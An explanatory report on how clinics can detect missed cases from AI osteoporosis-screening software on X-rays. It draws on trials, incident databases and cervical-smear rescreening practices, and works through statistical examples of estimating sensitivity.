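The strongest study of bone density software in use is *Osteoporotic Precise Screening Using Chest Radiography and Artificial Neural Network* (2024), by Chin Lin and colleagues at the National Defense Medical Center in Taipei. They ran their own software on chest X-rays from 40,658 people aged 40 or over who had no record of a DXA scan. It flagged 4,912 of them (12.1%) as high risk. Lin's team randomly assigned 2,456 of those flagged to be offered a free DXA scan and the other 2,456 to usual care, in which patients had DXA only if they or their doctors arranged it.

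| | Offered DXA | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged people | 2,456 | 2,456 |
| Accepted the free scan | 315 | – |
| Osteoporosis found by the free scan | 237 | – |
| Osteoporosis found by any scan | 272 (11.1%) | 27 (1.1%) |

The offer raised the number of diagnoses tenfold, and the randomisation leaves little doubt that the offer was the cause. It also led more people to start treatment (odds ratio 5.3), according to AuntMinnie's *AI could improve DEXA screening for osteoporosis*. Even among people the software flagged who did not meet the ISCD's criteria for testing, DXA confirmed osteoporosis in 70.2% (Hall, 2024, *Can AI Facilitate Improved Dual-Energy X-Ray Screening for Patients at High Risk*).

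But the trial included only people the software had flagged. Lin and colleagues offered no scans to the 35,746 people it had not flagged. The table shows how the software's sensitivity would vary with the number of those people who had osteoporosis. It assumes that 75.2% of all flagged people had the disease, the same proportion as among those who accepted a free scan.

| Share of unflagged people with osteoporosis | People missed | Sensitivity |
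|---|---|---|
| 2% | 715 | 84% |
| 5% | 1,787 | 67% |
| 10% | 3,575 | 51% |

The trial would have had the same result in all three cases. Even the last row, which implies that 18% of the whole group had osteoporosis, is plausible. *Real-World Validation of an AI-Based Opportunistic Osteoporosis Risk Stratification Tool* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Taiwanese survey found osteoporosis in 23% of men and 41% of women over 50, though the figures are not directly comparable because some of the trial's participants were younger.

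The usual-care group gives some idea of what happens to people whom software misses. Its members had a high risk of osteoporosis, but the trial arranged no scan for them, so they were in much the same position as people with a false negative. Ordinary care diagnosed osteoporosis in 27 of them during the trial. If three-quarters of the group, or about 1,850 people, had the disease, ordinary care found about one case in 70.

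This supports part of the FDA's reasoning about Rho. Where doctors find so few cases on their own, they can do little additional harm by ordering fewer scans because the software has falsely reassured them, at least over a few months. But ordinary care, which is supposed to catch the patients the software misses, is also unlikely to find them. Doctors might find a larger share of cases in a country with more bone scanning, and Lin and colleagues had excluded everyone with an earlier DXA scan, a group that would have included the patients with the most attentive doctors.

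Only 12.8% of the people offered a free scan accepted it. In an editorial on the trial, the radiologists Andrew Smith and Steven Rothenberg conclude that cost is not the main obstacle and that patients need better explanations. They also worry that a quarter of the scans found no osteoporosis. They ask for long-term follow-up, including of fractures in high-risk people who had no scan. That would show what happens to people who decline DXA, but if it covered only flagged people, it would again leave out those the software missed.

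### Bone studies that include unflagged people

VeriOsteo OP, from the Taiwanese company Acer Medical, estimates a T-score from a chest X-ray. Tu and colleagues ran it on stored X-rays of 2,336 patients at Taichung Veterans General Hospital and compared its estimates with DXA. The patients had DXA whether or not the software would have flagged them, so Tu and colleagues could directly count the cases it missed. Sensitivity was 69.7%, compared with 88.7% in the study that had supported the product's approval, and specificity was 84.6%.

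By back-calculation, about 1,200 of the patients had osteoporosis and the software missed about 360 of them. Of the patients it did not flag, 27% had the disease. Half of these patients had osteoporosis, so that share would be lower in a broader population. Only about 2,700 of the 18,500 people who had a chest X-ray that year also had DXA, usually because a doctor saw a reason for it.

Tu and colleagues suggest that sensitivity fell because 72% of their patients were men, while the software was trained mainly on data from women. Their results make this doubtful. The confidence interval for the software's AUC is narrower for women (0.831 to 0.866) than for men (0.794 to 0.854), although the interval for 648 women should be wider than the one for 1,688 men. The labels for men and women may have been swapped, in which case most of the patients were women and the fall needs another explanation.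 Tu and colleagues also call their validation independent, but the same hospital developed the software with Acer, according to *Advancing diagnostic equity through artificial intelligence chest radiograph screening for osteoporosis*. Like the accuracy studies of Rho and OsteoSight, this study provides no evidence about doctors' reliance on the software.

Another way to find false negatives is to follow patients and see who has a fracture. *Fracture risk scores using output from an opportunistic screen* (Syme, Cicero and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,361 Canadians for nine years after a spine X-ray. Three of the seven researchers work for 16 Bit. The researchers compared FRAX scores that included Rho's estimate of hip density with FRAX scores calculated without any density. Regulators have not approved entering Rho's estimate into FRAX. Adding the estimate moved 100 people into the low-risk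 group, and three of them later had a major fracture. Syme and colleagues write that these three could count as false negatives.

If a fracture after a low-risk result counts as a false negative, DXA has false negatives too. Using the real DXA result moved 165 people down to low risk, and six of them had a fracture. But a fracture after a low risk estimate may be bad luck and not a sign that the estimate was wrong.

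The same data show that a service would miss most of its mistakes if it relied on fractures to find them. Most of these people also had DXA, which moved 47 of them from Rho's low-risk group to a higher one. Only four of the 47 had a major fracture within nine years, so a service would have had no sign that Rho had underestimated the risk of the other 43.

### How breast screening counts its misses

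A missed breast cancer often grows into a noticeable lump within a year or two. If it is diagnosed before the woman's next screen is due, it is called an interval cancer. Programmes find these cases by matching their lists of screened women against a cancer registry, which records diagnoses from every hospital in the region. This works even if the woman never returns to the clinic that screened her and nobody there suspects a mistake.

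Interval cancer rate = interval cancers ÷ women screened × 1,000

Programmes can also estimate sensitivity from the same records:

Sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Both measures are approximate. Some interval cancers began to grow after the screen, so no reader could have seen them. A slow-growing cancer that readers missed may stay hidden until the next screen finds it, and the programme then counts it as a success. The interval cancer rate also rises with the time between screens, so programmes that invite women every year are hard to compare with those that invite them every two years. But if a programme starts missing more fast-growing cancers, its interval cancer rate will rise within about two years, and bone screening programmes have no comparable figure.

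The MASAI trial in Sweden used this measure to test AI. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report its main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious findings for them. Swedish women are usually screened every 18 months to two years. Researchers counted cancers diagnosed between two screens, or within two years of a woman's final screen.

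The group sizes in the table come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The numbers of interval cancers and cancers found at screening are calculated from the published rates.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
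| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept AI if it raised the interval cancer rate by less than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI than without it, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so AI narrowly met this condition. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant. The AI group also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, though the trial did not formally test this difference.

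The 73.8% sensitivity reported for ordinary screening is probably too high. Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Because women were assigned to AI or ordinary screening at random, both groups should have started with nearly the same number of cancers. The group without AI therefore probably had many similar cancers that went undetected and caused no symptoms during the trial, so they were counted as neither found nor missed. If that group also had 420 cancers, ordinary screening found only 62% of them. Even with a registry, breast screening programmes can count only the missed cancers that are diagnosed soon after screening.

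### A better average can hide a loss

The formula for combined sensitivity shows that MASAI and the experiment by Taib and colleagues can both be right, although their results seem to contradict each other. In that experiment, readers' sensitivity on cancers that the AI had missed fell by 32 points. The invented figures below assume 1,000 cancers, of which the AI marks 850. They reproduce the overall sensitivity in both MASAI groups and the 32-point loss.

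| | Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI marks the cancer | 850 | 640 | 755 |
| AI misses the cancer | 150 | 98 | 50 |
| All cancers | 1,000 | 738 | 805 |

Radiologists find 67 more cancers in total with AI, so a trial would correctly report a benefit. But the trial's totals would not show that they find 48 fewer of the cancers the AI misses.

MASAI's procedure could produce such a loss in two ways. A radiologist might trust a low score and look less carefully, which is automation bias. Also, only one radiologist, instead of two, reads a mammogram with a low score, so a cancer that the AI underestimates has fewer chances of being found, even if that radiologist is as careful as ever.

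Researchers could measure the loss without a new trial by running the AI on the stored mammograms of the women screened without it and identifying the cancers it would have missed. They could then compare the share of AI-missed cancers that radiologists found in each group. Because the assignment was random, a lower share in the AI group would be good evidence that the AI procedure had made radiologists miss some of these cancers. There would be few such cancers, however, so a trial of this size might detect only a large difference.

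### The precedent of computer-aided detection

American clinics widely adopted computer-aided detection (CAD), an older type of mammography software, and insurers paid for it, well before anyone had studied its effect in large numbers of ordinary patients.

Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, studied 43 American facilities, seven of which introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002. They had records of 429,345 mammograms and knew which women received a cancer diagnosis within a year. After the seven facilities introduced CAD, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which meant more false alarms, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, a change that chance could explain.

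These radiologists were new to CAD and were reading film, so their results may not apply to experienced users or digital mammograms. Lehman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, addressed this by studying 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, specificity was nearly the same, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way.

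Their most troubling result comes from 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. These radiologists' odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). At that ratio, a radiologist who finds 87% of cancers without CAD would find about 78% with it. We would expect such a drop if radiologists came to rely on CAD's marks, as in the London experiment by Alberdi and colleagues. But the mammograms were not randomly assigned, and the confidence interval is consistent with a much smaller effect. Pesapane attributes CAD's disappointing results partly to the way radiologists read alongside it, and sees the same conditions with today's AI.

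MASAI is much stronger evidence for modern AI than any that existed for CAD when clinics adopted it. Today's evidence for bone density software is closer to the early evidence for CAD, with good results on stored images but little information about whether clinicians miss more cases when they use the software.

### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

Using AI for a long time might also weaken the skills clinicians need when it fails. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for polyps. AI can mark polyps on screen during the examination. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a polyp that may turn into cancer).

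Budzyń and colleagues, whose 2025 study Sánchez describes, looked at four Polish centres that had introduced such AI. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). When the researchers adjusted for other differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

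If the fall was real, a patient examined without AI was less likely to have an adenoma found than she would have been a few months earlier. But the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. Sánchez points out that the examinations were not randomised, that each period lasted only three months, and that changes over time, in the season or in the type of patient could explain the result. A comparison with similar centres that did not use AI over the same six months would have helped to rule these out. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention because they had got used to the AI pointing out polyps.

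*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* examines the same question in a prospective Norwegian trial. The trial uses a slightly different measure, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds a polyp of at least 5 mm, because Norway's national registry records it.

The Polish study concerns examinations done without AI, so it does not measure automation bias, which arises while clinicians are using the software. Automation bias could add to a loss of skill, though. A radiologist used to software pointing out collapsed vertebrae may stop looking for them, and may also become worse at recognising them when she does look. Nobody has tested whether this happens in bone imaging.

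### Why incident records contain so few missed cases

When a medical device harms someone, American manufacturers and hospitals must report it to the FDA, which keeps the reports in a public database called MAUDE. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Nearly two-thirds of the reports concerned just two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood sugar meter. Of the 943 reports, 91% were classified as malfunctions, 9% as injuries and two as deaths, neither of which the device appears to have caused.

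Other searches found equally few reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 reports about 36 devices, 5.2% of those it examined. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combined MAUDE with safety notices from 18 European countries and found no report in either source for 826 of 903 AI devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 devices, typically about 15 months after approval. Recalls were more common among devices with no clinical performance study (7.8%) than among those with one (2.6%).

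None of these studies gives a number for missed disease, because the official categories have no separate entry for it. MAUDE sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths. The more detailed international codes that Ren and colleagues used include one for problems with a device's output, and 26 devices had at least one such problem, ten of which had been recalled. But that code also covers false alarms and wrong measurements, and a missed disease could also be recorded as a software or usage problem. The number of devices with a reported miss is therefore unknown, and even a complete list of those devices would not show how many patients had a disease that was missed.

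Babic and colleagues describe one clear false negative. In January 2019, software that assesses blood flow in the arteries of the heart gave a patient a negative result. The patient later had severe chest pain, a CT scan showed that the result had been wrong, and doctors arranged an urgent procedure. The company traced the error to one of its human analysts. The error was discovered because the disease caused pain that led straight to a better test. Osteoporosis rarely causes pain or leads straight to a better test.

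*AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists reasons device problems go unreported: staff do not connect the harm with the device, do not know how to report it, or work where reporting is unusual. For missed osteoporosis, a longer series of obstacles comes first. In the invented example with 10,000 screened women, 147 of the 400 missed women break a bone within eight years. Suppose half of the 147 then have DXA, one in ten of their doctors looks up the old X-ray and discovers that software had read it, and one in ten of those doctors files a report. The expected number of reports is 147 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.7.

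A doctor who notices that screening software missed a patient might still conclude that there is nothing to report. Manufacturers must report a malfunction if it could cause death or serious injury, but a malfunction means that the device did not perform as intended, and screening software is not intended to find every case. Rho's labelling states that the absence of a Rho report is not a negative finding, so on that reading a patient whom Rho misses has not received a wrong result.

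Babic and colleagues explain that individual reports in general have this problem. If software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and she turns out to be healthy, nobody can tell from her case whether the software malfunctioned, because one in five such patients should be healthy. Detecting a fault requires comparing many predictions with the true diagnoses. Babic and colleagues therefore propose that manufacturers submit regular updates on a device's performance and on changes in where and how hospitals use it. For bone density software, such updates would reveal misses only if they included DXA results from people the software did not flag.

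So the lack of reports is almost no evidence that bone density software misses few patients. If the software's sensitivity fell from 80% to 60%, the expected number of reports in the example would rise from 0.7 to 1.5.

### CervicalCheck and the re-reading of old smears

Cervical screening programmes can find false negatives without waiting for anyone to complain, because a laboratory can keep the slides from a smear test, a sample of cells from the cervix, and read them again if the woman later develops cancer. Ireland's national programme, CervicalCheck, audited earlier smears in this way. The audit became a national scandal because the programme did not make sure the women learned the results.

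A laboratory reported Vicky Phelan's smear as clear in 2011, and doctors diagnosed her with cervical cancer in 2014. CervicalCheck's audit then found that the 2011 result had been wrong, but she did not hear of this until 2017. She sued, and when her case ended in a settlement in April 2018, the public learned that there were many other cases like hers. Gabriel Scally, who led the official inquiry, reported that year on 221 women for whom the audit's reading differed from the original. CervicalCheck had left it to hospital doctors to tell the women, and most had heard nothing.

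The Irish government then commissioned a larger review. A panel from Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists re-read the slides of just over 1,000 women with cervical cancer and reported in 2019. It disagreed with the original result in about 30% of cases. It judged that 159 of the women had lost a chance to prevent the cancer or have it diagnosed earlier.

These figures do not give the laboratories' ordinary error rate, because the review included only women who developed cancer. Even a laboratory that read a million smears well would make some errors, and a review of cancer cases would pick them out. The reviewers also knew that every woman had cancer, and such knowledge can change how a reader interprets a slide, an effect known as hindsight bias. In routine work, a reader who finds a few slightly irregular cells may reasonably call the slide normal, since most women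 with such cells are healthy. The same cells look like an obvious warning to a reader who knows that the woman later had cancer.

Suppose that 100 of the slides are borderline and that a competent reader in routine work would call 30 of them abnormal. If reviewers call 60 abnormal because they know about the cancer, the review will count 30 extra misses that another competent reader would probably also have made. Reviewers can reduce this effect by mixing the slides with slides from healthy women and reading them all without knowing which are which. If they then call many of the healthy women's slides abnormal, they are reading more strictly than a routine laboratory would.

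Hindsight bias does not excuse the failure to tell patients. Doctors can tell a woman that a second reading differed from the first, and that the difference does not prove negligence, without first deciding who was at fault. CervicalCheck's doctors were unsure whose job it was to tell the women, and many women were not told.

Hospitals could re-read old X-rays for bone loss in the same way, since they usually store the images for years. But the Irish reviewers could start from a clear list of women with cervical cancer. A hospital that started from women with broken hips would include many who never had osteoporosis and leave out most of those the software had missed, because they have not broken a bone yet. A radiologist who knows that a woman later broke her hip will also see thin bone more readily on her X-ray.

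## Safeguards that reveal missed cases

CervicalCheck's reviewers began with women who already had cancer, so they learned of each missed case only after it had done harm. A bone clinic needs to know sooner, so its safeguards should be judged by whether they can reveal that the device is missing disease, and how quickly. Scanning a random sample of unflagged women with DXA does best on both counts, though it takes effort to arrange.

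### Scanning a random sample of unflagged women

In the invented example, software read the X-rays of 10,000 women and flagged 2,400. DXA confirmed osteoporosis in 1,600 of them. Suppose the hospital gives DXA scans to a random 500 of the 7,600 unflagged women and finds osteoporosis in 26.

Missed cases = 7,600 × 26 ÷ 500 = 395

Sensitivity = 1,600 ÷ (1,600 + 395) = 80%

Without these scans, the sensitivity calculated from the hospital's records would have been 100%. The new estimate is uncertain because a different sample of 500 women might have included 20 cases or 33. The 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged women with osteoporosis is 3.3% to 7.1%, which corresponds to 247 to 543 missed cases and a sensitivity between 75% and 87%.

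The table shows what the same check would find after the software's sensitivity fell to 60%.

| | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged women with confirmed osteoporosis | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Unflagged women | 7,600 | 8,000 |
| Osteoporosis found in 500 random scans | 26 | 50 |
| Estimated missed cases | 395 | 800 |
| Estimated sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| 95% range | 75% to 87% | 54% to 67% |

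The two ranges do not overlap. By the usual statistical standards, the hospital needs about 490 random scans before the change and 490 after to detect the rise in missed cases. Detecting the fall in positive predictive value took 800 scans of flagged women before and after, and a change in the mix of patients could have produced the same fall. Random scans avoid this problem because they let the hospital count cases among both flagged and unflagged women.

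If the hospital screens 10,000 women a year and spreads the 500 scans evenly, it will find about two missed cases per month before the change and four per month after it. It has roughly a 60% chance of detecting the problem within six months of the change, and about an 80% chance within a year. It could detect the problem sooner by concentrating the scans in the first two or three months after a known change, such as the arrival of new X-ray machines.

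Errors in DXA itself affect the estimated sensitivity. If DXA wrongly diagnosed osteoporosis in 1% of women without it, the 500 scans would show about 31 cases instead of 26, and the estimate would drop to 77%. A specialist should therefore check the DXA images of the apparent misses before anyone attributes them to the software.

The published accounts of Rho in Toronto and of the Taiwanese trial by Lin and colleagues describe no random sample of unflagged people.

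### When the sample contains no misses

A clinic that scans only a few unflagged women may find no osteoporosis and wrongly conclude that its software misses no cases. Cronin and Vickers found the same kind of mistake in a published cervical screening study. Under the rule of three, if the clinic scans n randomly chosen unflagged women and finds no osteoporosis, the share of unflagged women with the disease could still be as high as 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence.

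If a share p of unflagged women have osteoporosis, the chance that n of them, chosen at random, are all free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule's upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3 ÷ n.

| Random scans, none showing osteoporosis | Highest plausible share missed | Missed cases among 7,600 | Lowest plausible sensitivity |
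|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.5% | 570 | 74% |
| 100 | 3% | 228 | 88% |
| 300 | 1% | 76 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 23 | 99% |

In the invented example, where 400 women have missed osteoporosis, a clinic that scanned 40 unflagged women would have about a one in nine chance of finding no cases. Forty clean scans therefore do not rule out that the software misses a quarter of all cases.

### When only some flagged women have DXA

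The calculation so far assumes that every flagged woman has a DXA scan, but in the Sunnybrook study only about one in five did. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for such cases in 1983. It scales up the results separately for people with positive and negative results, as in the invented biopsy example from Cronin and Vickers:

Sensitivity = (flagged × share of scanned flagged women with disease) ÷ (flagged × that share + unflagged × share of scanned unflagged women with disease)

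Suppose 480 of the 2,400 flagged women and 500 of the 7,600 unflagged women have DXA scans, which find osteoporosis in 320 of the flagged women and 26 of the unflagged women. A hospital that counted only scanned women would calculate a sensitivity of 320 ÷ 346, or 92%. With the correction, the estimated totals are 1,600 cases among all flagged women and 395 among all unflagged women, which brings sensitivity back to 80%.

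The correction works only if the scanned women in each group resemble the unscanned women in that group. Random selection ensures this for the unflagged women, but the 480 flagged women may have had DXA because they looked frail. If only half of all flagged women have osteoporosis, there are 1,200 true positives, and the real sensitivity is 75%. Where doctors choose patients by something the hospital records, such as age or steroid use, statisticians can apply the correction within each age or steroid group and add up the results, but they can't correct for unrecorded reasons.

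### Costs and consent

Five hundred extra scans would add about a fifth to the 2,400 that the flagged women need. They are an inefficient way to find patients, because it takes 19 of them to find one case of osteoporosis, compared with one and a half scans among flagged women. Their main purpose is to measure how well the software works, although the 26 women they identify also get a chance of treatment.

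An unflagged woman may have no medical reason for a scan, so the hospital should tell her that it wants to check its software. Many women may refuse. In the trial by Lin and colleagues, the software had flagged everyone who was offered a free DXA scan, yet only 12.8% accepted. At that rate, the hospital would have to invite about 3,900 unflagged women to scan 500, and those who came would no longer be a random sample. If 5.2% of the women who came had osteoporosis but 8% of those who declined did, the software's real sensitivity would be 73% instead of the estimated 80%.

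More women might agree to a scan if the hospital asked them while they waited for their X-ray, as Sunnybrook did when it sought permission to use Rho, and scanned them on the same visit. The hospital should also record the age and main risk factors of those who refuse, to see how much they differ from the women who are scanned.

### What the 10% rule for smears has caught

US federal regulations already require laboratories to recheck at least 10% of the cervical smears their staff have called negative (eCFR, cytology standard). These must include both random smears and smears from women with an above-average risk of cervical cancer. An experienced reviewer must finish the recheck before the laboratory reports the results. Each year, the laboratory counts how many rechecked smears turned out to be abnormal. It also uses the rechecks when setting each person's daily limit, which cannot exceed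 100 slides.

Reviewing a random sample of negative smears before reports go out could expose a careless reader within weeks, but it seems to catch few missed cases. *Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review* (Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues, 2008) compared three kinds of check on 6,135 smears over a year. A full review of a random 10% of negative smears found seven false negatives. A review of negative smears from higher-risk women found 32. Rapid prescreening, in which someone looks briefly at every slide before the full reading, found 132. It took twice as long as the 10% review and about as long as the risk-based one.

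Routine screening had a sensitivity of 71.3%, and rapid prescreening raised it to 92.2%. Routine screening had missed about 180 abnormal smears, by back-calculation. A random 10% of the negative smears should have contained about 18 of these, but reviewers found only seven, overlooking more than half. A laboratory that multiplied those seven by ten would estimate 70 missed smears and a sensitivity of 87%.

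Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, describe the same problem across American laboratories. Most laboratories report sensitivities well above 95% based on rescreening, while large blinded studies find about 80%. In an earlier trial they cite, rescreening found only 30% of the missed smears with at least slight abnormalities, and none of those with more serious ones. The laboratory has already passed every rescreened slide as negative, so it has no known abnormal slides among them to test the reviewer.

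Renshaw and colleagues correct for this by dividing the measured miss rate by the sensitivity of the check:

True miss rate = measured miss rate ÷ sensitivity of the check

If a laboratory measures a miss rate of 5% with reviewers who find 30% of missed smears, the true rate is about 17%, which gives a sensitivity of 83%, close to the result of the blinded studies. Renshaw and colleagues used rapid prescreening on 51,792 smears in their own Montreal laboratory. The prescreener also saw abnormal slides, so they could measure how many of those she recognised. The corrected sensitivity was 85% in the first eight months and 88% in the next eight, and it ranged from 64% to 100% among individual staff.

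A quick check of every negative result can find more missed cases than a careful check of a small sample. In *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing*, Arbyn and Schenck pooled 14 studies in which all negative smears were given a quick second look. This would find 4.7 times as many extra abnormal smears as fully rescreening a random 10%, and 7.9 times as many with high-grade changes. However, the miss rate of the first reading, as estimated from the rapid reviews, was only 2.0%, far below the roughly 20% in the blinded studies, so the rapid reviews probably also overlooked many of the smears that the first reading missed.

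Random testing is still worth considering for bone clinics despite these results, because the smear reviewers repeated the test that had failed, whereas DXA is a better test than the software it would check. If a clinic used the American rule's mixture of random and higher-risk patients, it would have to scale up the results for each group separately to estimate sensitivity correctly. Suppose 1,600 of the 7,600 unflagged women have risk factors, and 240 of the 400 missed cases are among them. Scanning 250 women from this group and 250 from the remaining 6,000 would find about 44 cases, compared with about 26 in a random sample of 500. If the clinic then treated the 500 women as one random sample, it would estimate a sensitivity of 70% instead of the correct 80%.

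Welsh laboratories applied a similar check when they began using software to read smears in October 2012 (Castanon, 2020, *Technological advances*). Staff had to check about 20% of the samples that the software identified as negative before issuing a negative report. Castanon presents this as a way to reduce work, since people no longer had to look at the other 80%.

Laboratories can also track the share of smears each person calls abnormal, much as 16 Bit tracks the share of X-rays that Rho flags. Renshaw and colleagues tested how well this share reflects sensitivity. The correlation between the two was strong (0.83) when the laboratory's sensitivity was 85%, fell to 0.28 at a sensitivity of 88%, and disappeared in a group of staff selected to have an overall sensitivity of 95%. These correlations come from only 11 to 15 people, but they suggest that tracking this share reveals poor performance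 better than it reveals a small decline in good performance.

### Linking negative results to later scans and fractures

A hospital can search its own records for missed cases at little cost. Every month, it could check for later DXA results from women whose X-rays the software did not flag. If DXA finds osteoporosis within a year of the X-ray, the software probably missed it, because bone density seldom changes much in that time. 16 Bit used the same one-year limit when training Rho.

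This check might reveal a serious problem within a year or so, but it does not measure sensitivity, because doctors choose which unflagged women to scan. Known misses can also fall because doctors order fewer of these scans, so the hospital should divide the misses by the number of scans. In the earlier example of doctors who came to trust the software, that share stays at 10% even as known misses fall from 20 to two. Even so, Tu and colleagues used paired records to show that VeriOsteo OP missed a larger share of cases in Taichung than in the study behind its approval.

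Linking negative results to later fractures takes far longer. In the invented example, 18.6% of unflagged women break a bone within eight years when sensitivity is 80%, and 19.5% do when it is 60%. Researchers would need to follow nearly 30,000 unflagged women from before the drop in sensitivity, and as many from after it, for eight years to distinguish these rates with the usual statistical confidence. They could use a national fracture registry to find out whether a screening programme reduces fractures, but a clinic could not rely on the registry to notice that its software had deteriorated.

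### Re-reading earlier images

The American cytology standard also requires a laboratory to review all of a woman's available negative smears from the previous five years when she has high-grade changes or cancer. If the laboratory finds a significant discrepancy that affects her current care, it must tell her doctor and issue a corrected report.

A national audit of missed cases can be slow. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* describes one in Poland that identified 613 apparently false-negative smears that preceded cervical cancer, out of more than three million smears from 2010 to 2013. Experts re-read slides between 2018 and 2021, at least five years after the women had received their results. They received only 431 of the 613 because laboratories refused or were unable to hand over the rest. To guard against hindsight bias, the audit mixed in hundreds of randomly selected slides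 so that the experts could not tell which women had developed cancer.

A bone clinic that re-read X-rays after every fracture would waste much of its effort. In the invented example, only about one in ten unflagged women who break a bone within eight years is a missed case. The clinic would do better to start with women whose DXA scan has just shown osteoporosis, whatever the reason for the scan, and look up any X-ray the software read in the previous year. Like the American rule, this approach starts from confirmed disease.

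Re-reading can also suggest why the software failed. Rho, for example, detected a much smaller share of patients with low bone density on Fujifilm images than on GE images. If most of a clinic's misses came from one X-ray room, or from images that the software had rejected, staff could start looking for the cause there. To trace misses this way, they would need a stored record of every analysis, including those that produced no alert.

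### A local test set

A hospital can keep a set of X-rays from patients whose DXA results it knows and rerun the software on them after every update. The radiologist Paola Clauser worried that her colleagues might not notice when an update made their software worse. Hall reports that she recommends regular evaluation on a dataset that represents each institution's own patients, which she considers probably the most reliable solution. Her recommendation is an expert's judgement and is not based on a trial of such test sets.

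If the set includes 200 women with osteoporosis and the software detects 160 of them, its sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 86%. Comparing two versions is more precise because both are tested on the same images. If the new version missed 12 women whom the old one had detected, and detected only two whom the old one had missed, chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about 1% of the time. The hospital could run this comparison in an afternoon, before using the new version on patients.

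However, a fixed test set cannot reveal every kind of failure. In the invented example, sensitivity fell because the hospital bought new X-ray machines. The software would still find 160 of the 200 women in the test set, because their images came from the old machines. To detect the problem, the hospital would have to add images from the new machines and DXA results for the same patients, which could take months to collect in sufficient numbers. The hospital also has to keep the test set from the manufacturer, which might otherwise adjust the software to perform well on it.

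### Known cases slipped into routine work

A clinic can also test its staff by mixing unmarked cases with a known diagnosis into their ordinary work. When the Welsh cervical programme began in 1999, staff gave every negative or inadequate smear a quick second look. According to Castanon, at least two laboratories put known abnormal slides among these smears to see whether the reviewers would notice them.

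For osteoporosis, the most useful seeded cases would be CT scans with a collapsed vertebra that the software had missed. If radiologists reported 12 of 50 such fractures, their detection rate on cases without an alert would be 24% (95% range 12% to 36%). The clinic cannot calculate this rate, which is h₀ in the formula for combined sensitivity, from ordinary records. To find out whether the software has made radiologists less attentive, the clinic would have to seed similar cases before introducing it, or hide its results for half of the cases afterwards.

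Hidden test cases could expose automation bias within a few months, but they would not show how often the software misses disease. Staff must stop each test report before it reaches a doctor or a patient's record, and the cases must look current. Radiologists should know that the clinic runs such tests, but not which cases are tests. Knowing about the tests might make them more careful, which would benefit patients but also make the results better than they would otherwise be.

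Seeded images can also test whether X-rays are reaching the software. If the X-ray machine stops sending images, doctors see no alerts, just as they would if the patients were healthy. Sending one known positive image through the system every morning would reveal the fault the same day, much as scanning a phantom (a test object with known properties) reveals faults in a scanner.

### A second test for people with negative results

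Clinicians could also give every unflagged woman a second, cheaper test and send those with a positive result for DXA. *Modeling Cervical Cancer Screening Strategies With Varying Levels of Human Papillomavirus Vaccination* finds that repeatedly testing negative samples consistently reduces the number of missed precancerous changes but produces more false positives. This result comes from a mathematical model, not from patients.

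A second test helps less if it tends to miss the same people as the first. Suppose a second program also has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If its errors were unrelated to the first program's, it would find 320 of the 400 women the first missed and raise about 720 more false alarms. But two programs that read the same X-ray will probably both miss women with mild bone loss. If the second program found only 100 of the 400, the clinic would still miss 300.

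Shared errors also make the result look better than it is. A clinic could run both programs on all 10,000 women, confirm their findings with DXA and estimate the total number of cases from the overlap:

Estimated total = cases found by the first × cases found by the second ÷ cases found by both

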